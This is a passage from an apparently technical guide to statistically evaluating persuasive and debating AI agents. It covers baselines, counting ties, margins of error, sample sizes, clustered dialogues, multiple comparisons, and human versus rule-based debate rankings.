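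In debates run by Robinson and colleagues, Grok 3's rank depended on how it was set up. They tested it with ordinary instructions, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also look up arguments in a database. When people compared excerpts from the debates, these versions ranked ninth, fourth and second out of 22 debaters. A new agent that beat "Grok 3" could therefore have beaten a middling debater or one of the best. The most elaborate version isn't always the hardest to beat, either. In the ranking based on who conceded or withdrew a claim, the team without the database came third, the ordinary version 12th, and the team with the database 14th.

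A small change in an agent's instructions can change its score. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast, which played the target, statistics on how often the most successful targets had checked each claim, and limited how much checking it could do. They left the model unchanged and reused the persuaders' original messages. The target's Bradley–Terry score rose by 2.3% in the simpler games and 12.5% in the more complex ones, mainly because it spent less on checking.

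If a team spends weeks refining its own agent's instructions and writes the baseline's in five minutes, a win may show only that the extra work helped. To test a new method fairly, the team should give the baseline the same model, information and number of attempts, and put similar effort into its instructions. It should also publish the baseline's instructions so that others can run the same baseline.

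### When the baseline disappears

Companies regularly withdraw older models, and a team that used one as its baseline can then no longer run it. This matters less when the contest compares single replies side by side, because the team can keep using the baseline's saved replies. Xu and colleagues did this for all 20 of their models, whose answers AlpacaEval had already stored. But saved replies only cover the original scenarios, and the judge may be withdrawn too.

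A debate opponent or a fixed target has to respond to new messages, so saved text can't replace either one. A model with downloadable weights is safer for these contests because the team can keep its own copy.

If a team has to change its baseline, it should run the old and new ones against each other while both are available. Suppose the new baseline beats the old one 60% of the time, and a later agent beats the new baseline 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the agent would have beaten the old baseline 69% of the time, so the team could add that estimate to its earlier records. But in the three-agent cycle above, an agent with the same two results would beat the old baseline only 40% of the time. Before switching, the team can check whether such predictions are reliable by testing several existing agents against both baselines.

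## What does a tie mean, and how should it be counted?

In 1,000 scenarios, o3 compared single replies from Nozue and colleagues' main agent with those from the baseline ProCoT-p4g. The main agent won 35.1% of the scenarios, tied 39.2% and lost 25.7%. How good this record looks depends on what happened in the 392 ties and how they are counted.

### Different events with the same name

Suppose agents A and B both reply to Dana, the reluctant donor. A judge may call a tie if both answer her doubt about the charity well, but also if both ignore it, in which case the charity shouldn't use either agent. Nozue and colleagues' 39.2% tie rate combines both cases, so the ties could be mostly between good replies or mostly between bad ones.

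Whether two replies count as bad also depends on the judge's standard, which can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, in which people can choose either answer, call a tie or vote that both are bad. They used only pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ordinary ties didn't change. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest better models had raised people's expectations. An agent and its fixed baseline could therefore get more "both are bad" ties each year without either getting worse.

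Another kind of tie occurs when the judge prefers one reply in the first order and the other reply when the order is swapped. The difference between the replies was too small to outweigh the judge's position bias, but a less biased judge might have found a clear winner. Nozue and colleagues would also count a tie if o3 chose A in one order and called the replies comparable in the other, so o3 may have slightly preferred one reply in some of the ties.

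When there are several human annotators, a tie can mean that they saw no difference or that they disagreed. In the study of emotional support, which had five annotators, two votes for A, two for B and one for neither counted as a tie, and so did five votes for neither. But the split vote means that A suits some people and B suits others, which would matter to a team that could choose a different agent for each patient.

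In a debate judged by changes of opinion, a tie can occur because listeners don't change their minds, and many listeners in TreeDebater's full debates didn't. Two strong cases may have canceled each other out, two weak ones may have had no effect, or the listeners may have had firm opinions that no speech would change.

A debate that reaches its limit shows only that neither debater conceded before then. The draws that Robinson and colleagues report could come from two skillful debaters or from two stubborn ones that would never concede. A longer limit might have produced a winner. In some contests, such as MakeMeSay, running out of time counts as a failure for the persuader instead of a tie.

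### Four ways to count the same record

It is safest to report the win, tie and loss rates separately. But three separate rates don't rank agents in a single order, so researchers often reduce them to one number.

One way is to treat each tie as half a win, which gives the half-tie score. Chess ratings work like this, as Newman (2022) notes in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*. Another is to drop the ties and divide the wins by the wins plus losses, which gives the decisive win rate. A third is to subtract the loss rate from the win rate, which gives the net margin. For the record against ProCoT-p4g, the calculations are:

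half-tie score = 35.1 + ½ × 39.2 = 54.7%

decisive win rate = 35.1 ÷ (35.1 + 25.7) = 57.7%

net margin = 35.1 − 25.7 = 9.4 percentage points

The table applies the same rules to all three of the agent's contests.

| Baseline and judge | Wins, ties, losses | Half-tie score | Decisive win rate | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCoT-p4g, o3 | 35.1%, 39.2%, 25.7% | 54.7% | 57.7% | 9.4 points |
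| Simple, o3 | 54.4%, 30.4%, 15.2% | 69.6% | 78.2% | 39.2 points |
| ProCoT-p4g, two people | 72.5%, 8.8%, 18.7% | 76.9% | 79.5% | 53.8 points |

The tested agent did better than ProCoT-p4g, although its 35.1% win rate may look low on its own. With 39.2% ties, two equal agents would each win half of the remaining 60.8%, or 30.4%.

A higher win rate doesn't always mean a better record, because the loss rate can be higher too. Against ProCoT-p4g, the agent won 37.8% of the 45 ethics scenarios and lost 35.6%. It won 34.2% of the 73 health scenarios but lost only 16.4%. Counting each tie as half a win, it scored 51.1% on ethics and 58.9% on health.

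The half-tie score and the net margin always rank agents in the same order, because the half-tie score is 50% plus half the net margin. The decisive win rate can give a different order because it excludes ties. The agent has almost the same decisive win rate in the last two rows of the table, but its net margin is 14.6 points higher in the last row because the people called far fewer ties than o3 did.

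If a new vaccination agent beats last month's version in three scenarios, loses in one and ties in 96, its decisive win rate is 75% and its half-tie score is 51%. Both are correct. The new version usually wins when a scenario doesn't end in a tie, but ties are so common that the team would gain little by switching.

### Matching the rule to the kind of tie

Counting a tie as half a win makes sense when the judge chose each agent once, because half a win is the average of the two verdicts. It is harder to justify when both replies were bad. Chatbot Arena's ratings count a tie as half a win for each model, and *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses a similar rating method, does the same when a voter says both replies are bad. Under this rule, two agents that fail in every scenario score 50% against each other, as would two excellent ones.

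The choice of rule also matters when a team compares results from different years. Suppose an agent has 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses against its baseline. A year later, more demanding judges reject both replies in five scenarios the agent had won and three it had lost. The record becomes 45 wins, 28 ties and 27 losses, although neither agent has changed. The win rate falls from 50% to 45% and the half-tie score from 60% to 59%, but the decisive win rate stays at 62.5%.

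The Chatbot Arena votes followed this pattern. Chen and colleagues found that the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes showed no trend. They also corrected for the harsher standard by estimating each month's change from other unchanged models and subtracting it, which reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A team that uses human judges for years could make a similar correction by including a few old pairs of replies in every new round.

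### Putting ties into the formula

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, so researchers have to drop them or split them between the two agents before using it. Two extensions of the model, one from 1967 and one from 1970, predict how often two agents will tie. In the formulas below, x stands for eᵃ and y for eᵇ, where a and b are the strengths of agents A and B.

The older one is the Rao–Kupper model:

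probability that A wins = x ÷ (x + θy)

probability that B wins = y ÷ (y + θx)

probability of a tie = 1 − the other two probabilities

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain that a judge can't perceive very small differences, so it calls a tie when the difference it sees is below some threshold. The number θ (theta) represents that threshold. Setting θ to 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which has no ties. The larger θ is, the bigger the difference has to be before the judge names a winner.

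Davidson's model starts from a different requirement, that A's wins divided by B's wins should always equal x ÷ y, however many ties there are:

probability that A wins = x ÷ (x + y + 2ν√(xy))

probability that B wins = y ÷ (x + y + 2ν√(xy))

probability of a tie = 2ν√(xy) ÷ (x + y + 2ν√(xy))

Here ν (nu) controls how common ties are. Newman points out that it equals the odds of a tie between two evenly matched agents. They tie half the time if ν is 1 and never if it is 0. Some papers write ν where this formula has 2ν, so their values are twice as large for the same data.

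The record against ProCoT-p4g can serve as an example. Only the ratio of x to y matters, so the baseline's y can be set to 1. In Davidson's model, x is the agent's wins divided by its losses, and ν comes from the number of ties:

x = 35.1 ÷ 25.7 = 1.37

ν = ½ × 39.2 ÷ √(35.1 × 25.7) = 0.65

With this value of ν, two equally strong agents would tie about 39% of the time. The Rao–Kupper model reproduces the record when x = 1.25 and θ = 2.31. The chance of a win is then 1.25 ÷ (1.25 + 2.31) = 35.1%, and the chance of a loss is 1 ÷ (1 + 2.31 × 1.25) = 25.7%.

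The two models give different estimates of how much stronger the agent is. If ties were impossible, Davidson's model predicts that the agent would beat ProCoT-p4g 57.7% of the time, the same as its decisive win rate. The Rao–Kupper model predicts 55.6%, which is closer to the half-tie score. The record isn't enough to determine which is right, because each model has two adjustable parameters and can match any single set of win, tie and loss rates if none of them is zero.

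The models are more useful for predicting contests that never took place. Nozue and colleagues didn't compare the two baselines, ProCoT-p4g and Simple, on the DailyPersuasion scenarios. The agent's ratio of wins to losses is 3.58 against Simple and 1.37 against ProCoT-p4g, so under Davidson's model ProCoT-p4g is 2.6 times as strong as Simple (3.58 ÷ 1.37). The agent's contest with Simple gives a ν of 0.53. With ν set to 0.59, halfway between the values from the agent's two contests, the model predicts that ProCoT-p4g would win 47% of its comparisons with Simple, tie 35% and lose 18%. This prediction is reliable only if the agents don't beat one another in a cycle and one value of ν suits every pair.

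### When one tie parameter is not enough

The two contests gave different values of ν even though they used the same judge and scenarios. One possible reason is that ProCoT-p4g works more like the tested agent than Simple does.

Similar models tie more often in Chatbot Arena votes. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million of these votes and found ties in 44% of votes between versions of the same model, 43% between different sizes of the same generation, and 35% between unrelated models. The difference mostly remained when they compared pairs with similar gaps in strength. Pairs that worded their answers more alike also tied more often. A high tie rate may therefore show that an agent writes much like its baseline, which is likely when a team tests a new version against the previous one.

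In such cases the counting rule can change the conclusion. Bakshi and colleagues found that when two versions of a model didn't tie, the better one won more often than the Bradley–Terry model predicted. With ties dropped, the effect was large enough to raise a predicted 70% win rate to 76%. The figure would be 73% with ties counted as half wins and 74% with Davidson's model.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, also found that one tie parameter was too few for Chatbot Arena. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which each have only one, had errors of more than 10% when fitted to its ties. When the researchers gave each pair of chatbots its own tie parameter, built from a separate contribution by each chatbot, the errors became about a hundred times smaller.

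*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) instead lets the tie parameter depend on the question. It also treats "both bad" as a separate result by adding an imaginary bad model with a fixed strength of zero. Two models with low strengths are more likely to be rated "both bad", so a model's strength also indicates how good its answers are in absolute terms. For persuasive agents, this could distinguish a tie between a weak agent and a weak baseline from a tie between a strong agent and a strong baseline.

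Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, found that Davidson's model fitted clearly worse than three simpler rules, which gave each side a full win for a tie, gave each side half a win, or dropped the tie. In the largest test, the ranges meant to contain 90% of the observed results contained only 38% with Davidson's model, compared with 92% for half wins and 85% for dropped ties.

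Those results came from testing 16 programs that sort data into categories on up to 132 datasets, not from judgements of text. The more accurate program won on each dataset, and Wainer created many of the ties by counting differences as ties when they were small compared with the variation between repeated tests. The comparison may also have been unfair to Davidson's model, which had to predict the number of ties as well as the wins. The paper also describes its formula for the chance of a win as applying only when there is no tie, but in Davidson's model that formula gives the chance of a win among all results, ties included. The study is a good reason to check whether a tie model fits the data, but weak evidence against using one for persuasion.

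### Whether a tie means equal skill

In the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, ties are most common between equally strong agents. Elo moves two agents' ratings closer together after each tie, so a strong agent loses points when it and a weak agent both correctly name the capital of France.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether such ties carry useful information. They used three collections of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 on text conversations, 24,000 on answers that used web search and 30,000 on questions about images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each were draws. They predicted each vote in order from the current ratings, then updated the ratings with the result. In a second run, they still predicted every vote but did not update the ratings after draws.

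Skipping those updates improved the predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an updating version of the Bradley–Terry model, and less for the other two systems. The gains are small in absolute terms. On the image questions, for example, the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy rose from 46.96% to 47.46%. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen updates brought no overall gain, so the improvement came from ignoring draws in particular.

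The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Most other ratings made no clear difference, although the most subjective questions had fewer draws. The gap between the two models' own ratings also mattered little. Only the pairs with the largest gaps tied less often, by between 4% and 11%.

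This fits Bakshi and colleagues' finding that similar models tie more often. Equally strong models can write very different answers, and models of different strength can give the same answer to an easy question. A tie may therefore depend more on the question and on how alike the answers are than on whether the models are equally good.

Ignoring ties matters less in a contest with a fixed baseline than on Chatbot Arena, where each model gets different questions and one may get more easy ties than another. Agents compared with a fixed baseline all face the same scenarios. If ties count as half a win, a scenario in which every agent ties with the baseline adds half a point to each agent's score, which makes the gaps between agents smaller but can't change their order.

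### Stubborn targets and one-sided topics

Persuasion tasks rarely have a single correct answer, so ties from identical correct answers should be uncommon. But the target can also cause ties, much as an easy question does. For example, two agents tie when a donor would give to both of them or to neither, even if one agent is more persuasive.

Nozue and colleagues published the number of targets that each agent persuaded in their English donation experiment, grouped by starting attitude. These totals set limits on how many targets responded the same way to the tested agent and to Simple.

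| Starting attitude | Targets | Persuaded by Simple | Persuaded by the tested agent | Same result with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen or very keen | 129 | 116 | 126 | 113 to 119 (88% to 92%) |
| Undecided | 56 | 12 | 20 | 24 to 48 (43% to 86%) |
| Reluctant | 53 | 3 | 21 | 29 to 35 (55% to 66%) |
| Explicitly unwilling | 62 | 0 | 14 | 48 (77%) |

Ties were most common among the keen targets, nearly all of whom agreed to donate whichever agent asked. They were also more common among the unwilling targets, most of whom refused both agents, than among the reluctant ones. Dropping the ties would remove most of the keen and unwilling targets from the score, so the result would depend more on the reluctant ones. This helps show which agent is more persuasive, but it leaves out how often the choice of agent made no difference.

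The hardest questions didn't produce more ties in Tang and colleagues' data, but the most stubborn targets here produced many. This is probably because of the scoring. A voter can prefer the better of two poor answers, but a target either donates or refuses, so two failed attempts tie. A stubborn target should therefore cause fewer ties when a judge compares the two attempts side by side.

A one-sided topic can have the same effect in debates. When the same side won both of TreeDebater's debates on a motion, neither debate was a tie, but together they gave the same information as a tie.

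The type of scenario seems to matter in side-by-side comparisons too. Against ProCoT-p4g, the tested agent tied in 26.7% of ethics scenarios and 49.3% of health scenarios. The published figures don't show whether the health scenarios were easier, the agents gave more similar advice, or o3 contradicted itself more often.

### What to report about ties

A team should state which verdicts the judge could give and which other events it recorded as ties, then publish the number of wins, losses and each kind of tie. For Nozue and colleagues' 392 ties, that would mean separate counts for two good replies, two bad replies and inconsistent verdicts. If there are several annotators, readers also need to know how many saw no difference and how many disagreed. In a debate, the equivalent counts are the listeners who didn't change their position and the debates that reached the limit.

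When the result is a target's decision, the team should report how many targets both agents persuaded and how many neither did, since these counts can't be worked out from each agent's total. Preferably, the team would report them separately for each starting attitude.

Any single score also needs its formula beside it, even within one paper. In their study of prior beliefs, Carro and colleagues drop ties in one measure and count them as half wins in another. If the team also publishes the original counts, readers can recalculate the score with whichever rule they need.

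## How many dialogues does a reliable result need?

Two equally persuasive agents will rarely get exactly the same score on a test, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. Before calling one agent better, a team needs to know how large a gap could arise by chance alone. It can make a first estimate of that gap from just the numbers of wins, ties and losses.

### The margin of error

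If each win scores 1, each tie 0 and each loss −1, the average score is the net margin (the win rate minus the loss rate). Its standard error measures how much the margin would typically vary if the team repeated the test with new scenarios:

standard error = √((w + l − (w − l)²) ÷ n)

Here w is the win rate, l the loss rate and n the number of comparisons. This is the ordinary formula for the standard error of an average, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing beside every score. For the main agent that Nozue and colleagues tested against ProCoT-p4g, with 35.1% wins and 25.7% losses in 1,000 comparisons, the calculation is:

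√((0.351 + 0.257 − 0.094²) ÷ 1,000) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, so here it runs from about 4.6 to 14.2 points. If the researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true margin. The whole interval is above zero, so chance alone would rarely produce such a lead.

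If the same rates came from only 100 comparisons, the interval would run from −5.8 to 24.6 points, and the agents might well be equally persuasive. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

This interval covers two kinds of chance, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates. The agent may reply better or worse to the same scenario each time, and the team may happen to pick scenarios that suit the agent. Running each scenario several times reduces only the variation in replies, so the team needs more scenarios to reduce the effect of which ones it picked. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, adds that two models can clearly differ on a fixed set of questions without clearly differing on the wider population of similar ones. A team that plans to use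 its agent outside the test therefore needs the wider interval, which covers both kinds of chance.

If two agents have faced the same baseline on the same scenarios, the team should compare their scores scenario by scenario. Some scenarios are easier than others for both agents, and subtracting one agent's score from the other's removes this shared variation. Suppose each agent's margin has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between the margins has a standard error of 2.8 points if the scores are uncorrelated, but only 2 points if their correlation is 0.5.

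### The sign test

The sign test drops the ties and measures how surprising the split between wins and losses would be if the agents were equal. Each remaining comparison would then be like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the real one. *WavAlign* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue models, gives the two-sided version for wins, ties and losses. When there are more wins than losses, it is:

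p = 2 × the probability of at least W heads in W + L tosses

W is the number of wins and L the number of losses. The probability is doubled because an equally large lead for the other agent would have been just as surprising. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

In Wang and colleagues' comparisons of single debate speeches, TreeDebater won 33 and lost 13 with DeepSeek. Equal agents would produce a split this uneven less than once in 200 tests (p = 0.0045). With Gemini, it won 27 and lost 17. Equal agents would produce a split that uneven about one time in six (p ≈ 0.17).

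The Gemini result doesn't show that the two systems are equal, either, because the 95% interval for TreeDebater's net margin runs from about −5 to 38 points, which includes both no lead and a very large one. Lee (2026) argues in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that inconclusive comparisons often reflect too few judgements rather than equal models. To show that two agents are nearly equal, a team should decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within that range.

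TreeDebater's net margin was 30.3 points with DeepSeek and 16.7 with Gemini. The interval for the difference runs from about −15 to 42 points, so we also can't conclude from the two p-values that its lead was larger with DeepSeek.

The sign test also works for success rates if both agents try to persuade the same targets. Targets that both agents or neither persuaded are ties, so only those that exactly one agent persuaded affect the result. For yes-or-no results like these, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a slightly less cautious version of the test, McNemar's mid-p test.

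Nozue and colleagues' main agent persuaded 250 of 300 simulated donors in the Japanese experiment, and ProCoT-p4g persuaded 228. The totals for each starting attitude imply that at most 62 donors were persuaded only by the main agent and at most 40 only by ProCoT-p4g. Even that least favorable split gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the main agent's lead is significant at the usual 0.05 level, though possibly only just.

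### How many comparisons to plan for

Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many comparisons it takes to show that one agent is better than another when both have faced the same baseline. Only comparisons that distinguish the two agents are informative. These made up 61% of comparisons with the most informative baseline and 45% with the least informative.

| Better agent's share of informative comparisons | Informative comparisons needed | Total needed if 61% are informative | Total needed if 45% are informative |
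|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

These numbers are for a one-sided sign test, which can only show that a chosen agent is better. If the agents are equal, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that the chosen agent is better. Its power is 80%, so it detects a real advantage of the stated size four times out of five.

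In the top row, for example, two equal agents would each win about 308 of the 617 informative comparisons. A given agent would win 329 or more only about 5% of the time, so an agent needs roughly 329 wins to pass the test. An agent with a true win rate of 55% wins 339 on average and reaches 329 about 80% of the time.

Detecting an advantage half as large takes about four times as many comparisons. Even with the most informative baseline, detecting a 55% win rate takes more than the 750 prompts in the test that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied. If the judge also rates each win as clear or slight, a test that uses these ratings needs about a fifth fewer comparisons.

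The same table also works for comparing an agent directly with its baseline, with ties as the uninformative comparisons. Nozue and colleagues' 39.2% tie rate against ProCoT-p4g leaves 60.8% of comparisons decisive, which is close to the 61% column. A team that expects to win 55% of decisive comparisons, with a similar tie rate, would need about 1,000 scenarios.

Lee uses a stricter standard, a two-sided test with 90% power:

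decisive judgements needed = 2.63 ÷ (decisive win rate − 0.5)²

For a 55% win rate, this gives about 1,050 decisive judgements instead of 617. Lee suggests estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 implies a full test of about 731. But a pilot that small gives only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 42% to 70%. If the true win rate were 70%, 66 judgements would be enough, while at 50% no number would reliably show a winner. It is safer to plan for the smallest advantage that would matter in practice.

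### When dialogues are not independent

All these calculations assume that the comparisons are independent, meaning that the random error in one is unrelated to the random error in another. Persuasion tests often break this assumption because their dialogues share annotators, topics, simulated targets or a judge.

Nozue and colleagues' 600 human ratings covered only 300 pairs of dialogues, and if one annotator preferred the tested agent's dialogue, the other was more likely to prefer it too. When ratings come in groups of size m and have a correlation of ρ (rho) within each group, the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information is:

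effective number = number of ratings ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If paired ratings correlate at 0.4, the effective number of ratings is 600 ÷ 1.4, or about 430. The interval for the agent's 53.8-point lead then widens from ±6.3 to ±7.5 points. This makes little difference to such a large lead, but it could make a small lead statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Grouping raises the standard error more when the groups are larger. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping. In the TreeDebater study, the 66 DeepSeek comparisons came from at most 13 motions, an average of at least five per motion. TreeDebater may have found particularly good material on some motions, which would help it in several comparisons at once.

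If all the comparisons were independent, the interval for TreeDebater's 30-point lead would be 12 to 49 points. If comparisons on the same motion had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would be about 5 to 55 points, and with a correlation of 0.4 its lower end would be about zero. The study doesn't report this correlation, so the p-value of 0.0045 probably overstates the evidence.

Adding more dialogues on the same topics soon stops helping, and new topics add much more information. If comparisons on the same motion have a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of them on 13 motions would carry no more information than 13 ÷ 0.4, or about 33, independent comparisons. The same kind of limit applies to a team that tests its agent 1,000 times on ten simulated donors. The team would learn much more by adding new donors than by repeating tests on the same ten.

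Grouping matters less when scenarios rarely repeat. Lee found that it made almost no difference in Chatbot Arena votes, where people write their own questions. Nozue and colleagues took one dialogue from each of their 1,000 DailyPersuasion scenarios, so their interval of 4.6 to 14.2 is probably more accurate than an interval from a few debate motions would be.

However, every comparison in that test used the same judge and the same instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured the effect of this on Chatbot Arena data, using three judges and five versions of the instructions. A 95% interval based on one judge and one version should contain the average result across all of them 95% of the time. With 100 matches it came reasonably close to that rate, but with 2,000 it contained the average only 78% of the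 time, because the extra matches narrowed the interval without correcting the judge's bias.

### Why repeated runs may add little

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so it gives nearly the same answer each time. Ten runs of one dialogue at this setting therefore provide little more evidence than one run. Nozue and colleagues used a temperature of zero for the model they asked ten times per turn whether the target would donate, so the other nine answers probably added little to the first.

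Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make a result more precise. A simulated donor who gives 60% of the time at the normal temperature may always give at temperature zero, and one who gives 40% of the time may always refuse. The difference between the two donors then grows from 20 points to 100, so the score depends more on which donors the team chose. It is better to keep the normal temperature, run each scenario a few times and average the results. In Miller's example, two runs per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

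### Resampling by topic

A team can allow for shared topics without knowing the correlation. With 13 motions, it draws 13 times at random from the list, allowing repeats. It pools all the comparisons for each motion drawn, calculates the net margin, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of those margins form the interval.

Resampling should keep all the comparisons on a motion together. If TreeDebater's wins came mostly from three motions, some resamples would include those motions several times and others would leave them out, so the margins would vary widely. Resampling individual comparisons would hide this variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to differently worded versions of a question, resampling whole questions instead of single wordings.

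The method needs results for each topic, but Wang and colleagues published counts grouped by stage and side. It is also less reliable with few topics, because 13 motions can't cover the full range the team might have chosen. If the same annotators or simulated targets appear in many topics, the team has to account for that separately.

### The danger of reporting the best of many variants

Suppose a team writes 27 versions of its agent's instructions, none of them better than the baseline. If it tests each version separately at the 5% level, there is a 75% chance that at least one will appear better. With 100 comparisons per version and 39% ties, the best version would lead the baseline by about 16 points on average. With 1,000 comparisons, the lead would still be about 5 points. These figures assume independent tests and would be somewhat lower if the versions shared scenarios.

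Messing simulated picking the best of 27 equal models, because Meta reportedly tested that many private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch and published only the best score. With 4,676 matches, one judge and one set of instructions, this selection added 56 Elo points, enough to make a model appear to beat an equal opponent 58% of the time. Averaging over three judges and five versions of the instructions reduced the gain to 32 points, or an apparent win rate of about 55%.

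The same problem arises when researchers search one set of results for striking differences. Nozue and colleagues' agent did much better in marketing scenarios than in ecology scenarios, and a test of those two domains alone gives a p-value of about 0.01. But the dataset's 35 domains form 595 pairs. Even if the domain made no difference, about 30 of those pairs would show a significant difference at the 5% level. The result doesn't prove that the agent is better at marketing, but it is a reason to test more marketing and ecology scenarios.

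One remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. In Holm's method, a team with 27 tests compares its smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 27, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 26, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every comparison it runs, including any the team might have left out of its paper.

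Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. Dementaviciute and colleagues looked for features that might explain why some persuasion tests rank models alike. Whether a test measured rational persuasion or manipulation seemed to matter, with a p-value of 0.036, but the p-value rose to 0.39 after they corrected for the other features they had tried.

A team that only wants to choose the best version can instead pick it using one set of scenarios, then compare it with the baseline on new ones. Luck in the first score won't carry over to the second test, so the team can report the second result without correcting for the 26 versions it rejected.

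## Does the winner depend on who decides?

More comparisons make a result more precise, but they don't show whether a different judge would have picked the same winner. In some contests people read the dialogues and pick the winner, and in others language models do. The debaters can also decide the winner themselves, or formal rules can determine it from the moves each side makes.

### The same debaters, ranked twice

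Robinson and colleagues ranked 22 debaters twice, once by readers' votes and once by formal rules. They ran 192 debates on one topic, the trade-offs of British government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Thirteen debaters were computer science students. The other nine were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in the three set-ups described earlier for Grok 3.

The PERSUASIO platform uses rules for persuasion dialogues that Henry Prakken published in 2006. It treats every sentence as one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, asking another kind of question, conceding or retracting. Each move allows only certain replies. For example, a speaker asked "why?" can give a reason, make a supporting claim or retract. The platform keeps a list of the claims each speaker has committed to. A speaker loses by conceding the opponent's original claim or retracting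 their own.

For the other ranking, 3,234 people in the UK compared four-turn excerpts from two different debates. They chose the more persuasive of two speakers on the same political side, or said they were equally persuasive. The researchers used six pairs of excerpts for each of the 231 possible pairs of debaters, and seven people judged each pair of excerpts, for a total of 9,702 judgements. The table shows each model version's rank among the 22 debaters, first with readers and then under the formal rules.

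| Model | Ordinary instructions | Team of agents | Team with database |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3rd, then 4th | 5th, then 11th | 1st, then 13th |
| Grok 3 | 9th, then 12th | 4th, then 3rd | 2nd, then 14th |
| Mistral Medium | 8th, then 2nd | 7th, then 8th | 6th, then 5th |

Readers ranked all nine model versions above all 13 students. Under the formal rules, a student whom readers had ranked 15th came first. Robinson and colleagues write that people took six of the top ten places in the formal ranking, but their table lists five.

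They conclude that the models' polished style does not reliably come with sound argument, and that people are much more competitive when the winner is decided on logic. The full rankings only partly support this. Under the formal rules, all nine model versions finished in the top 14, and students took the bottom eight places. The model ranks higher in 90 of the 117 possible pairings of a model version with a student. The models therefore did better than most of the students by either measure, though by less under the formal rules.

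The two rankings disagree most within each group. They put only 39 of the 78 pairs of students in the same order, the number expected by chance, and 14 of the 36 pairs of model versions. Readers' votes did not predict which student would do better under the rules. Winning readers' votes and winning under the rules may take different abilities, or chance may have decided much of the order in at least one ranking.

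### What a formal win measures

Chance probably affected the formal ranking more. The students filled only 60 places in the debates, fewer than five each on average, while the model versions averaged 36. If 13 equally good debaters each had an even chance of winning each of five debates, the chance that at least one would win all five is 34%, so the top student's rank may reflect luck rather than skill.

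The researchers also chose only GPT-4o and Grok 3 to debate the students, so Mistral Medium's second place comes from debates with other models. Its rank relative to the students depends on how both did against the same opponents. The researchers acknowledge these problems and give no confidence intervals for either ranking.

Even with many more debates, a formal win would not show that the winner's arguments were sound. The debater who gives way loses, and no step in the rules checks whether a reason is true or supports the claim. A debater who accepts a decisive objection therefore loses, but could have drawn by repeating the refuted argument for 40 turns.

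Each model also judged for itself whether it had conceded or retracted. Robinson and colleagues accept that some models may be readier than others to admit defeat, which would distort the ranking. Their instructions may have added to this by describing conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. In the teams, some agents drafted possible sentences, including concessions, and another agent picked the most persuasive, so how often a team conceded depended partly on its design. The formal ranking may largely measure willingness to concede. Although GPT-4o's most elaborate version fell from first to 13th, this is weak evidence that it reasons badly.

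The readers' verdicts and the rule-based results also came from different material. Readers saw four turns and usually could not tell how the debate ended, so a speaker could impress them in those turns and concede later. A clearer comparison would have readers judge whole debates and a neutral judge decide whether anyone had conceded.

Formal rules don't have to depend on concessions. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) used the QuAD method, which scores each argument by the strength of the arguments that support and attack it. A debater gains nothing by refusing to concede under this method, but someone first has to work out which arguments support or attack which. When language models ranked the same arguments with simple instructions, their rankings matched QuAD's more closely for short arguments than for longer ones.

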